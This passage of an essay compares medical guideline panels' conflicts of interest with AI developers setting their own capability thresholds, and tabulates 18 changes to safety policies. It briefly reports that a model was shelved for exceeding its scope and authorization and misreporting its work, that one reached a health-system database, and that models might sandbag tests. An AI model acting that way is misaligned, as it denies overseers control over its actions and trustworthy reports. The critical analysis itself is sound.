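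Asking members to explain their own conflicts is probably the weakest of these rules. In a survey that the institute cites, only 7% of guideline authors believed their relationships with industry had affected their recommendations, but nearly 20% believed industry had influenced their coauthors.

The institute also wrote that funders "should have no role" in developing a guideline. Some experts wanted to go further and ban industry money. Guidelines for severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, illustrate their concern. Eli Lilly was the main funder of the guidelines, which covered its own sepsis drug, and many panel members had ties to the company. Lilly and the panel said the recommendations rested on good randomized trials. Many outside experts thought the panel had undervalued other research on standard treatments and neglected the drug's side effects. Because of these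 conflicts of interest, readers had little reason to trust the panel, even if it was right.

The standards also cover intellectual conflicts. The institute's definition includes anyone who had published research directly related to a recommendation or worked on a grant for such research. By that definition, Paul Whelton should not have chaired the 2017 hypertension panel, because he had led the SPRINT trial. But the definition would also disqualify most people who know the subject well, so an organizer who applied it strictly would need a chair from a neighboring field.

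### The network's principles

The Guidelines International Network, a worldwide association of organizations that write guidelines, published nine principles on conflicts of interest in 2015. They overlap heavily with the American standards but are stricter about who can vote and more practical about who can chair a panel.

| Question | Institute of Medicine, 2011 | Guidelines International Network, 2015 |
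|---|---|---|
| Can people with conflicts join the panel? | Only if it can't work without them, and only as a minority | Organizers should make every possible effort to avoid it |
| Can one of them chair it? | No | If there is no alternative, a co-chair without conflicts must lead |
| Can they decide on recommendations? | No specific rule | Not if they have a direct financial conflict |
| When do members declare their interests? | Before the organizers choose them | On a standard form, with updates at each meeting |
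| Who oversees the rules? | The organizers | An oversight committee |

The rule on votes lets a panel learn from an expert without giving that expert a vote. Someone who consults for a drug company can explain how a trial worked, then leave while the others decide what to recommend. However, the rule covers only direct financial conflicts, so SPRINT's investigators could still have voted on the new blood pressure cutoff.

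The principles also don't require the organization behind a guideline to disclose its own interests. A medical society could depend on drug-company sponsorship, or gain donations and attention from a wider definition of a disease, and still follow all nine principles.

Most of these rules are voluntary, but some are enforced. Since 2020, one leading Canadian medical journal has accepted only guidelines that follow the network's principles. French law bars people with conflicts from working on health guidelines, and anyone who hides a relevant interest risks up to five years in prison and a fine of €75,000. The French authorities can also strike down the national health agency's advice if the agency mishandled its experts' interests.

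### Keeping the reviewers apart from the judges

The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), a panel of 16 volunteers, decides which screening tests and preventive treatments most American insurers must cover free of charge. Research centers under contract to a federal agency find and summarize the studies, and the members then judge whether the benefits outweigh the harms. USPSTF's *Our Members* page links to forms that anyone can use to comment on draft work, nominate a member or suggest a topic.

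The Task Force's 2008 rules, as the Institute of Medicine described them, excluded anyone whose income from expert testimony or similar work exceeded $10,000 a year. For smaller financial conflicts and for intellectual ones, the chair and vice chair could require a member to disclose the conflict to the other members or to sit out the discussion of a particular recommendation. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidelines for the health service, barred people with conflicts from leading its panels. It also has separate staff review the evidence and invites comments on drafts.

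The American College of Chest Physicians took the separation furthest in its guidelines on drugs that prevent blood clots. It put specialists in research methods, such as epidemiologists and statisticians, in charge of summarizing the evidence and rating its quality. Heart and lung specialists with modest conflicts could help write the recommendations, but they didn't make the final decision on the quality ratings.

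This division of labor makes sense because a biased expert can influence a guideline long before the vote, by framing the question, choosing which treatments to compare or deciding which trials to trust. Recusing that expert from the vote would not undo this influence.

A separate review team helps only if it is independent and is asked the right questions. The 2017 hypertension panel's evidence committee met neither condition, because a SPRINT trial author led its review and the review left out harms.

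Panel members seldom recuse themselves. The Institute of Medicine cites a study of FDA advisory committees whose members regularly disclosed valuable financial interests but rarely stepped aside. Public comment lets family doctors and patients point out a harm the panel has missed, but drug companies can comment too, and the panel decides whom to believe.

### Eight questions before moving a cutoff

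A panel with no conflicts of interest could still widen a disease definition carelessly. The 2013 study of 16 publications on disease definitions found that none of the panels had rigorously assessed the harms of its changes. That study prompted the Guidelines International Network to set up a working group in 2014, according to The Conversation's *How to rein in the widening disease definitions*.

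*Guidance for modifying the definition of diseases* (Doust, Vandvik and colleagues, 2017) presents the resulting checklist. The 13-member group drew 12 possible issues from earlier research, collected several rounds of expert feedback, met for a day, and cut the list to eight. The table lists the eight items, with answers for the 2017 hypertension change based on the evidence about that guideline.

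| Item | What a panel should establish | Hypertension, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition changes | How the new definition differs from the old | Cutoff lowered from 140/90 to 130/80 |
| Number of people affected | How many more or fewer people get the diagnosis | About 31 million more American adults |
| Trigger | Why the definition should change | Chiefly the results of SPRINT |
| Prognostic ability | How well the new definition predicts outcomes that matter to patients | Risk varies widely, and most of the newly labeled people are at low risk |
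| Precision and accuracy | Whether repeated tests, and different doctors, would agree | An ordinary reading can differ from a careful one by far more than ten points |
| Potential benefits | What the newly diagnosed people gain | Good evidence for high-risk people, little for low-risk people |
| Potential harms | What they lose through side effects, worry and cost | Fainting and kidney problems, which the panel's evidence review didn't assess |
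| Balance | Whether the benefits outweigh the harms | Probably yes at high risk, doubtful at low risk |

The counts for the second item can be surprising. In *How Will Patients Benefit From Redefining Obesity?*, Sharma, an obesity doctor, applies the checklist to a proposal to diagnose obesity only when body fat is harming someone's health. The usual definition is a body mass index (BMI) over 30, and the proposal would remove the diagnosis from the 5% to 15% of people above that line who are fairly healthy. But Sharma estimates that 40% to 50% of people with a BMI between 25 and 30 have significant health problems partly due to their weight, so the new definition would add far more patients than it removed.

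The checklist's sixth item probably matters most. It says that a panel should look at the people who have the disease only under the new definition, and not assume that they will benefit as much as sicker patients did in earlier trials. Sharma quotes Doust and colleagues on this point, and accepts that anyone redefining obesity would need trials in the people the new definition adds. The ADA's 2003 committee would have had trouble meeting this standard, since WHO found no trial evidence that treatment prevented diabetes in the group defined by the lower fasting cutoff.

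Harms can be hard to foresee. One campaign encouraged doctors to treat pain as a "fifth vital sign", alongside measurements such as pulse and temperature, and in effect lowered the threshold for treatment to any pain score above zero. *Musculoskeletal healthcare* explains that compassion for patients motivated the campaign, but the change may have helped to drive the opioid epidemic because companies were marketing opioids misleadingly at the same time. A panel that considered only the direct effects of treating pain would have missed this harm.

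It is important to ask these questions in advance because later results can mislead. If five in every 100 people with diabetes would lose a foot, and a new definition adds 100 people who would not, the amputation rate halves without any improvement in care. Doust, Treadwell and Bell (2021) warn in *Widening Disease Definitions* that panels can then cite this apparent success as a reason to diagnose even earlier.

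The checklist doesn't tell a panel how to weigh one harm against another, so two careful panels could complete it and still disagree. It also isn't entirely neutral. *Reforming disease definitions* (Moynihan, Brodersen and colleagues, 2019) reports that the researchers who applied it to the hypertension guideline in 2018 concluded that most of the newly diagnosed people could only be harmed. That is a strong conclusion, since a diagnosis might persuade some low-risk people to exercise or eat better. Two of the three researchers, Jenny Doust and Paul Glasziou, had helped to write the checklist.

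### Putting generalists in charge

Moynihan and colleagues wanted to change who defines diseases as well as how. They proposed panels led by family doctors, with disease specialists, experts from other fields and members of the public. No member could have financial ties to industry or stand to earn more from a wider definition. People with these conflicts could still give evidence.

Their argument rests on what different doctors see at work. Kidney specialists treat patients whose kidneys are failing and wish someone had caught the problem sooner, while family doctors see many older people with slightly low kidney function who will never have a symptom. Both views are accurate, but specialists have dominated the panels. John Ioannidis, the Stanford critic of weak medical research, had argued in 2018 that professional societies should stop writing disease definitions altogether.

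Under the proposal, doctors might also treat a cutoff as the point at which to discuss a diagnosis with a patient, instead of making one automatically. They could periodically review old diagnoses and withdraw those that no longer help, much as they already review a patient's medications.

There is some evidence that panelists' specialties or professions affect their judgments. The Institute of Medicine cites a review of 22 studies, which found that doctors who performed a procedure generally judged it appropriate in more situations than doctors who didn't. In five studies that compared panels from one discipline with mixed panels, the mixed panels were generally more conservative. That supports the idea that generalists would draw narrower definitions, although narrower definitions aren't necessarily better.

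Generalists also have interests. Twelve of the proposal's 13 authors were general practitioners, and it would give their profession more power. Wider definitions also create unpaid or rushed work for family doctors, who have to manage most of the new patients. Specialists could be too quick to accept a new diagnosis, but a panel of overworked family doctors could be too slow to accept a useful one. Including members of the public might help, but they may find it hard to contradict the doctors beside them. Moynihan and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for their proposal isn't yet mature.

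### Did anything change?

Getting organizations to follow such rules has been difficult. The Institute of Medicine concluded in 2011 that guideline developers' adherence to quality standards had been "unsatisfactory and unreliable for decades", as quoted in the 2016 commentary *Nondisclosure of Financial Interest in Clinical Practice Guideline Development*. In the commentary, someone who had promoted better methods in the 1990s admits that reformers at the time barely mentioned disclosing financial interests because they thought the need for it was obvious.

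Policies have since become more detailed and much stronger, according to the same commentary, but panels don't always meet them. Just over half of the people who wrote the American Diabetes Association's 2021 standards of care had recent financial conflicts, although the Institute of Medicine had said ten years earlier that people with conflicts should be no more than a minority of a panel.

Panels also still rely mostly on members to report their own interests, and about a third of guideline authors leave some out. In the United States, an organizer could check doctors' disclosures before appointing a panel by using Open Payments, a public federal database in which drug and device companies must report what they pay doctors. The database can reveal an undisclosed consulting fee, but not whether the fee affected a recommendation, and it doesn't cover intellectual conflicts or the interests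 of a medical society.

The heart organizations show that stricter rules on industry money are achievable. In 2008 they allowed half of a panel's members to have industry ties, provided that those members didn't vote on relevant recommendations. By 2017 their hypertension panel had no members with such ties, yet it lowered the cutoff for high blood pressure. Keeping industry money off a panel therefore won't by itself stop definitions from widening. The reform didn't necessarily fail, though, because the lower cutoff may have been right, at least for people at high risk.

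Other before-and-after evidence is mixed. One guideline contained far fewer strong recommendations after its organizers tightened their conflict rules, but FDA committees voted for approval more often after Congress effectively excluded members with conflicts.

Gestational diabetes, the form that begins in pregnancy, comes closest to testing whether a more independent panel would choose a different definition. In 2010, an international panel recommended changes that would double or even triple the number of pregnant women diagnosed, based on new evidence that treatment at the lower thresholds might benefit mothers and babies. Three years later, the US National Institutes of Health convened an independent panel to review the change. The Conversation reports that this panel rejected it because there was no convincing evidence that the newly diagnosed women would benefit. The panel also worried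 about the cost and about side effects of the label, such as more cesarean births.

The second panel asked more about harms than panels usually do. But it differed from the first in its members as well as its relationship to the original decision, so the disagreement can't be attributed to independence alone. One case also can't show how independent panels usually decide.

Nobody has yet shown that the 2011 standards, the network's principles or the checklist led panels to choose better cutoffs, or even different ones. The Institute of Medicine expected others to pilot its standards and evaluate their validity, and Doust and colleagues asked for the same testing of their checklist. The case for these rules therefore rests mainly on evidence that conflicts can bias judgment, and on most of the rules costing little.

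### Independence from the government

All these reforms assume that whoever appoints a panel wants it to be impartial. In June 2025, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., cited conflicts of interest when he dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which recommends vaccine policy to the CDC. He then chose their replacements.

Dismissing the whole committee was an unusual way to deal with conflicts of interest, however common they were among the old members. The standards and principles handle conflicts person by person, through disclosure, recusal or exclusion, while dismissing everyone also removes the members who have none. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) describes Kennedy as an anti-vaccine activist, and his position on the committee's subject was well known. In a panel member, that would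 raise the question of an intellectual conflict, but the usual rules don't cover the official who appoints the panel.

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On March 16, 2026, Judge Brian Murphy ruled that Kennedy's choice of "distinctly unqualified" people had broken the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires such panels to be balanced. Murphy blocked 13 appointees from serving and set aside votes the new committee had taken, including one to weaken the recommendation that newborns receive a hepatitis B vaccine. The same order blocked the CDC's January cut to the number of routinely recommended childhood vaccines.

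The government appealed only the part of Murphy's ruling about appointments. At a hearing on October 6, the appeals court's chief judge, David Barron, said Murphy hadn't explained in his order why the law allowed him to block the appointees. Raymond reports that the committee hadn't met since the ruling and had canceled two meetings. The Trump administration argued that the ruling had left the committee with too few members to issue recommendations, and that any new appointees might be blocked too. So the balance requirement let outsiders challenge a one-sided panel, but it didn't produce a working panel.

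The Preventive Services Task Force has less protection. Reuters' *US Health Secretary Kennedy Jr. adds eight new members* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court affirmed Kennedy's authority over the Task Force in June 2025. The case, *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management*, concerned whether the Constitution allowed the secretary to appoint people whose recommendations bind insurers. The Court held that it did, which preserved the Task Force's power over insurance. Its reason was that the secretary, a politician, can remove the members at will and review their recommendations before they take effect.

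Kennedy has since used that authority. His department canceled the Task Force's July 2025 meeting, a government shutdown prevented the November one, and the meeting planned for March 2026 was postponed. In May he removed two of the panel's leaders. *RFK, Jr. is turning his attention to another vital health advisory group* (Kovac, 2026) reported in July that Kennedy was preparing to appoint new members. The Task Force hadn't met for a year when he named eight on September 17, half the panel's usual size.

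The eight new members include a family physician and a pediatrician, but also a gastroenterologist, a diagnostic radiologist and two heart specialists. The Task Force decides on coverage for tests such as breast cancer screening, which radiologists carry out. Given the evidence that doctors tend to favor the procedures they perform, these appointments could make the panel more inclined to recommend screening, even if no new member takes industry money.

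## Which way do a developer's interests push, and where does the medical comparison fail?

Radiologists, disease specialists and drug companies tend to gain when more people count as patients, while an AI developer usually gains when fewer of its models count as dangerous. So if money biases where both groups draw the line, it should push disease cutoffs down and capability thresholds up.

| Decision | What usually suits a drug company | What usually suits a developer |
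|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Something slightly raised in many healthy people | Something current models do badly |
| Where to draw the line | Low | High, or too vague to pin down |
| Whether a case has crossed it | Yes | Not yet |
| What follows | Long-term treatment with its drug | Cheap safeguards and a prompt release |

A developer that crosses a threshold faces costs and delays. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and eleven days later many of Astra's training and testing jobs were still waiting. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), from OpenAI, acknowledges "great cost and delays to frontier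 research", though the break-in at Hugging Face, rather than the threshold, caused some of that. OpenAI also warned that its safeguards might slow, pause or stop customers' legitimate work, including some that didn't appear related to cybersecurity.

### How much time a higher threshold buys

Suppose that capability on some index rises 14 points a year. A developer that sets its threshold 7 points higher postpones the safeguards by about six months:

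delay = points added ÷ points gained per year = 7 ÷ 14 = 0.5 years

A test that underrates the model by 7 points has the same effect, without anyone touching the threshold.

Putting off the safeguards for six months can save a developer a lot of money. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's share prospectus, gives Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%. If the safeguards cost 1% of revenue (an invented figure) and revenue stayed at that level, the delay would save about $336 million, or 9% of operating profit over the six months. A late release could cost far more. Anthropic's revenue had grown 45% in three months, but Mowshowitz considered that poor for the company and attributed it partly to how impressive OpenAI's Astra was.

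If progress were faster, at 28 points a year, the same change to the threshold would delay the safeguards by only three months. But the strongest model the developer could release without them would still be almost 7 points above the old threshold, so the public would face the same level of danger for less time.

Lowering a disease cutoff adds patients for as long as the new cutoff lasts, whereas raising a capability threshold only postpones the safeguards, because better models will eventually reach the new threshold unless the developer raises it again. If model scores rise 14 points a year, a developer that raises the threshold by 7 points every six months might never have to introduce the safeguards.

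### Reasons to find that a model has crossed

Not all of a developer's interests favor a high threshold. A dangerous ability is still an ability, and a company can advertise it. Two days after placing Astra at the Critical level, OpenAI launched it with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that matches people at most tasks.)

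*The Price of Safety Claims* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's training pause, says that earlier danger warnings from AI companies "felt more like flexing muscles at a launch event". It treats the pause as more serious because OpenAI had stopped real work. That seems a sensible way to tell a serious warning from advertising. Advertising a danger also helps a company only if the model goes on sale, so it gives the company a reason to announce a danger it can manage, but not one it can't.

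Securities law gives a company another reason to be candid. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. American investors can sue a company that misleads them about something important to the value of its shares, so hiding evidence that a model had crossed a threshold could be expensive. However, a prospectus also has to attract buyers, and Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's played down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety. Securities law is also meant to protect investors, and a risk to other people matters to them only so far as it could affect the company.

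Strict rules can also hurt a company's rivals. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* suggests that the extra computing for OpenAI's new monitoring makes it harder for new developers to enter the market. Smaller companies would spend less on this computing, but the cost of designing such a system or securing a data center is largely fixed, so it takes up a larger share of their budgets.

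A large developer might therefore want a lenient threshold if it binds only itself, but a strict one if it binds every developer. On November 30, OpenAI proposed limits that every leading developer would have to respect. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI argued that a company holding back alone can lose ground to competitors, and its proposal doesn't specify the threshold. A company sincerely worried about a race would propose much the same thing, so the proposal reveals little about OpenAI's motives.

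People outside the companies also have interests. Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that developers are "strongly incentivized to downplay the risks" because an honest estimate would put off investors and make policymakers question whether the companies should exist. Their essay appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI, and they write that disaster is the most likely result if anyone creates artificial superintelligence. Someone who has publicly taken that position has an intellectual conflict when judging whether a threshold is too strict. Safety researchers and evaluators may also raise money and build a reputation more easily by finding dangers than by finding none. Unlike the developer, however, these outsiders can only criticize a threshold and cannot change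 it.

### Two costly decisions

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections before deciding whether the model needed them. The protections included filters against help with weapons and more than 100 security controls. One control limited how fast data could leave Anthropic's systems. Because a model's files are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them, which gives the company a chance to notice.

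Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began work on these protections because it expected that a later model might require them, although its previous model had not. A company that cared only about next quarter's revenue would probably have declared Opus 4 safely below the threshold.

The sacrifice was limited, though. Anthropic described the extra computing for the filters as "moderate", launched the model anyway, and kept the option of removing the protections if it later found that Opus 4 hadn't crossed the threshold. The decision was also less voluntary than it looked, because Anthropic's own policy at the time required the stronger protections unless the company had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold, and it hadn't determined that for Opus 4. In a post from the same day, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling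 on its safety commitments*, a critic accused the company of weakening other promises.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected the model to be much better at working without human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", or in how it told users what it had done. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that The Wall Street Journal found out about the decision first and that OpenAI confirmed it later that day.

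This is only indirect evidence about thresholds, because GPT-6.1 Astra failed tests of its behavior, not of its dangerous abilities. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold it back, since few customers want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. The company could afford the loss more easily because it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other models, Sol and Luna, the week before. Still, it canceled the model shortly before launch when it could have released it with a warning.

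OpenAI's decision to put the original Astra at the Critical level bears more directly on thresholds, but the break-in at Hugging Face makes it hard to interpret. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the release had slipped by some weeks "because everything was paused after Hugging Face" and OpenAI then took extra time over safety. The company might have reacted less strongly without the embarrassment of that incident. Even so, Astra was on sale less than four weeks after OpenAI first said it might be Critical.

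These cases show that developers don't always choose immediate revenue, but they can't show that developers judge thresholds without bias. A biased developer can decide in its own favor too often without doing so every time. Suppose a developer faces 20 close calls, and an impartial judge would find the threshold crossed in ten of them. A developer that finds it crossed in only six is biased, but it can still point to six cautious decisions that went against its interests. An outsider would have to see all 20 calls to notice the bias. In medicine, the anemia panel narrowed a definition even though most of its members had industry ties, but that doesn't prove such ties are harmless.

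A company can also choose a sacrifice that it can easily bear. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged that the company would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, quotes Amodei conceding that this is much shorter than the 60 days or more discussed elsewhere in the same post. Reece thinks the pledge would still help stop each model from immediately improving the next. That may be right, but a two-week delay is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if safety required a year's delay.

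### Where the comparison with medicine fails

Drug companies pay some of the people who write medical guidelines, but they don't usually write the guidelines themselves. The people who do also have patients, colleagues and professional rules to consider. A developer writes its own threshold and then judges its own model against it. If consulting fees can bias a panel, one would expect more bias when the company itself makes the decision, so this difference strengthens the warning from medicine. It also makes medicine's remedies harder to copy. One such remedy is for panelists with conflicts to sit out the vote, which a company can't do when it sets its own policy.

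Medicine also has better evidence. The SPRINT trial tested a blood pressure target by counting heart attacks and deaths. Nobody can run a similar trial by releasing a dangerous model to half the world and measuring the harm. AI companies can sometimes show directly that a model has an ability. In OpenAI's tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-defended web browser and turned them into a working attack on the computer running it. But such a test can't measure how many criminals would use the model this way after its release, or how much damage they would cause.

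Collman and colleagues reviewed five developers' policies, all dated March 2025 or earlier, and found no process for estimating the chance of a catastrophe. Without such a process, a developer with a conflict of interest can more easily interpret thin evidence in its own favor. Bias is also harder to prove, because critics of a capability threshold can't show that it is too high in the way that critics of a disease cutoff can show that treatment didn't help the newly diagnosed.

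Errors in testing also tend to favor the developer. An ordinary blood pressure reading may be too high or too low, but a test of a model generally shows only the minimum it can do, because users may later find ways to get more out of it. Collman and colleagues add that a highly capable model might deliberately do badly on a test. A company that doesn't test thoroughly could therefore benefit from a bias toward finding that its model has not yet reached a threshold. In medicine, by contrast, more testing usually finds more patients, which is what a drug company wants.

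A systolic blood pressure of 140 means much the same this year as last year, but AI models change every few months and the tests for them become less useful. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material in training, so it built another version of the test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. OpenAI also writes that each new level of capability brings new complexity, which makes it hard for safety arguments about AI to be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

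A developer may therefore have good scientific reasons to revise a threshold often. This weakens the comparison with medicine, because a change that suits the company is less suspicious when the science is changing quickly. The pace also creates more opportunities for bias. Eight years passed between major reviews of the American definition of hypertension, whereas a developer makes a new threshold determination with almost every important model.

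Patients who take a blood pressure pill get both the benefit and the side effects, and they can refuse it. But someone harmed by an AI-assisted attack may never have used the model or had any say in its release. The Milwaukee Sun reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that an OpenAI model had already gained access to a database belonging to Australia's health system. Market pressure does little to prevent harm to strangers, so this difference strengthens the case for outside control. It may also help explain why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, whose faults would have been obvious to paying customers. A threshold for biological weapons mostly protects people who aren't customers, so a developer has less commercial reason to get it right.

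Much of the evidence about AI models is also secret, sometimes for good reason. OpenAI was still telling the software's maintainers about two of the flaws that Astra had found, and publishing the details too early would have helped attackers. But secrecy removes a check that worked in medicine. WHO could read the studies behind the ADA's lower cutoff for prediabetes and reach a different conclusion, and family doctors could do the same with the hypertension guideline. Secrecy also rules out one of the best ways to study bias. Researchers could compare the votes of FDA advisers with and without industry ties because both groups had heard the same evidence. Outsiders rarely see enough of a developer's evidence for their judgments to be compared in this way.

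## Have developers moved thresholds in their own favour?

Outsiders rarely see the evidence behind a threshold determination, but they can see when a developer rewrites a threshold, because the companies publish their policies. They can therefore list the changes and judge which way each one went, roughly as Moynihan and colleagues did for disease definitions in 2013. Of 18 changes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind made between October 2024 and August 2026, nine loosened the rules, five tightened them, and four are hard to classify.

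### Eighteen changes

A change counts as "looser" if some model would need fewer safeguards or less testing than under the old wording, "stricter" if some model would need more, and "unclear" if either could be true. These labels don't reflect whether a change was wise, since loosening a threshold can be good policy.

The main weakness of this method is that nobody neutral has done the coding. Developers have an interest in the answer. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, has an intellectual stake because it has publicly accused several of those companies of breaking their promises. In the 2013 study, six researchers compared their judgments, while each code here is based on a single reading.

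Most of the table's entries come from the policies and change logs of Anthropic and OpenAI. Watchorn and Frederiksen, board members of the campaign group Electronic Frontiers Australia, describe the changes to Google's cyberattack threshold and tests. The table omits the 2026 revisions of Anthropic's automated-research threshold.

| Date | Change | Code | Developer's reason | Nearest release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
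| Oct. 15, 2024 | Anthropic: ability to self-replicate prompts more testing, not automatic safeguards | Looser | The ability doesn't need those safeguards at the level first chosen | A week before an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Oct. 15, 2024 | Anthropic: full tests every six months, not three | Looser | Rushing made the tests worse | Same |
| Oct. 15, 2024 | Anthropic: new threshold for AI that advances AI development | Stricter | Progress could outpace its ability to manage risks | Same |
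| Mar. 31, 2025 | Anthropic: new threshold for help to state weapons programs | Stricter | Clarifies when existing safeguards aren't enough | Seven weeks before Claude Opus 4 |
| Apr. 15, 2025 | OpenAI: persuasion dropped | Looser | Doesn't fit its criteria for severe harm | A day before o3 |
| Apr. 15, 2025 | OpenAI: nuclear and radiological risks moved to a research list | Looser | Full study requires classified information | Same |
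| Apr. 15, 2025 | OpenAI: safeguards adjustable if a rival lacks them | Looser | A rival could raise the risk whatever OpenAI does | Same |
| Apr. 15, 2025 | OpenAI: "medium" risk limit on releases replaced | Unclear | "Low" and "medium" played no practical role | Same |
| Apr. 15, 2025 | OpenAI: formal reports on safeguards | Stricter | Guides release decisions | Same |
| May 14, 2025 | Anthropic: more insiders excluded from its security standard | Looser | They add little to the relevant risks | Eight days before Claude Opus 4 |
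| Sept. 2025 | Google DeepMind: new manipulation threshold | Stricter | Addresses large-scale harm from manipulative models | Two months before Gemini 3 Pro |
| Sept. 2025 | Google DeepMind: cyberattack threshold reworded | Unclear | Focuses on the most critical threats | Same |
| By Nov. 2025 | Google DeepMind: harder cyberattack tests | Looser | The old tests would soon be inadequate | In time for Gemini 3 Pro |
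| Feb. 5, 2026 | OpenAI: misalignment safeguards limited to models that can work alone for long periods | Looser | This was always the intended meaning | Same day as GPT-5.3-Codex |
| Feb. 24, 2026 | Anthropic: promise not to proceed without adequate safeguards dropped | Looser | Pausing alone could make the world less safe | Weeks after Claude Opus 4.6 |
| May 26, 2026 | Anthropic: novel-weapons threshold reworded | Unclear | Better tracks the threat | Within weeks of a release |
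| Aug. 18, 2026 | OpenAI: rewrite of its framework announced | Unclear | Future models need a broader approach | 16 days before Astra |
| Aug. 18, 2026 | OpenAI: wider monitoring and isolation of models in training | Stricter | Internal work has become more dangerous | Same |

The totals depend on how finely each document is divided. OpenAI's April 2025 update fills five rows and could fill more. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the update also stopped requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are existing models with some extra training. If all the changes made on one date count as a single change, four are purely looser, one is purely stricter, and five are mixed or unclear.

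The practical effects of the changes are more revealing than the totals. Three of the five stricter changes added thresholds for abilities that the company said its models didn't yet have, so they required no new safeguards at first. Some of the looser changes removed a duty that was about to apply. The clearest exception is OpenAI's monitoring in August 2026, which was expensive and took effect at once.

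### Anthropic's changes

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, would have required the ASL-3 safeguards for a model that could copy itself and keep running without human help. In October 2024, the company reduced this trigger to a checkpoint, at which it would test the model further and prepare the stronger safeguards faster. Anthropic said it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. That is a believable account of a first guess that turned out to be too cautious, but the change log doesn't give the evidence for that conclusion.

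The same update relaxed some rules that Anthropic had just failed to meet. Its latest tests had finished three days late, and the new policy extended the interval between tests from three months to six. The old policy also required a safety margin, so that tests would give warning before a model trained with six times as much computing crossed a threshold. Anthropic (2026) admits that tests in one area weren't designed to establish that margin, and the new policy dropped the sixfold figure. The company disclosed these lapses itself, judged that they posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of its compliance. A deadline that produces rushed tests may well be a bad deadline, but a rule does little to constrain a company that relaxes it after every miss.

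Anthropic made the change with the most awkward timing on May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. The ASL-3 security standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated, state-compromised insiders from the attackers it was meant to stop. Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

Anthropic argued that the weapons threat comes from large numbers of people getting access to a model without filters. It said this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the filters than through theft, and that few employees could steal the model anyway. But a thief could post the model online, which would also give large numbers of people unfiltered access. Anthropic may have removed a requirement that it didn't need, or one that it couldn't meet in time for the launch. Its internal records of which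 security controls were ready, and when, would help to settle this.

It is hard to classify the change to Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold as stricter or looser because its parts moved in different directions. The March 2025 version covered models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state program. Since May 2026, a model has had to be able to replace a scarce, world-leading specialist, which seems stricter. But the team it helps now needs only millions of dollars and some recent PhD graduates, so a model might cross the new threshold without adding much to a state program. Anthropic explains the revision in only one line, so outsiders can't easily tell which models it expected to classify differently.

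### What OpenAI stopped tracking

Before April 2025, OpenAI tested whether its models could persuade and manipulate people. In its new framework, it tracked only dangers that were plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy, and it concluded that persuasion didn't qualify. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would deal with persuasion by other means, such as restricting political campaigning with its products and investigating misuse.

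OpenAI dropped its persuasion threshold because persuasion didn't meet criteria that OpenAI itself had written. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, found experts divided over the change. Oren Etzioni, former chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, called it a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. A safety researcher from outside OpenAI thought it reasonable, because persuasion is hard to test before release and its harms are less clear-cut than those of a biological weapon. Google DeepMind added a threshold for manipulation five months later, so developers can evidently set thresholds for this kind of risk.

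OpenAI's new release rule may be no looser than its old one, although it appears to be. The old rule barred the release of any model that posed more than a "medium" risk after safeguards. The new rule allowed the release of models rated High if they had sufficient safeguards, so the two rules could permit much the same releases.

The clause that lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards if a rival lacks them drew more criticism. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, saw it as a race to the bottom. The critic Gary Marcus said it showed that competitive pressure, rather than safety, drove OpenAI's decisions.

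The conditions OpenAI attached to the clause would prevent its careless use. The weakest condition is that OpenAI must stay more protective than its rival, which is easy if the rival has almost no safeguards.

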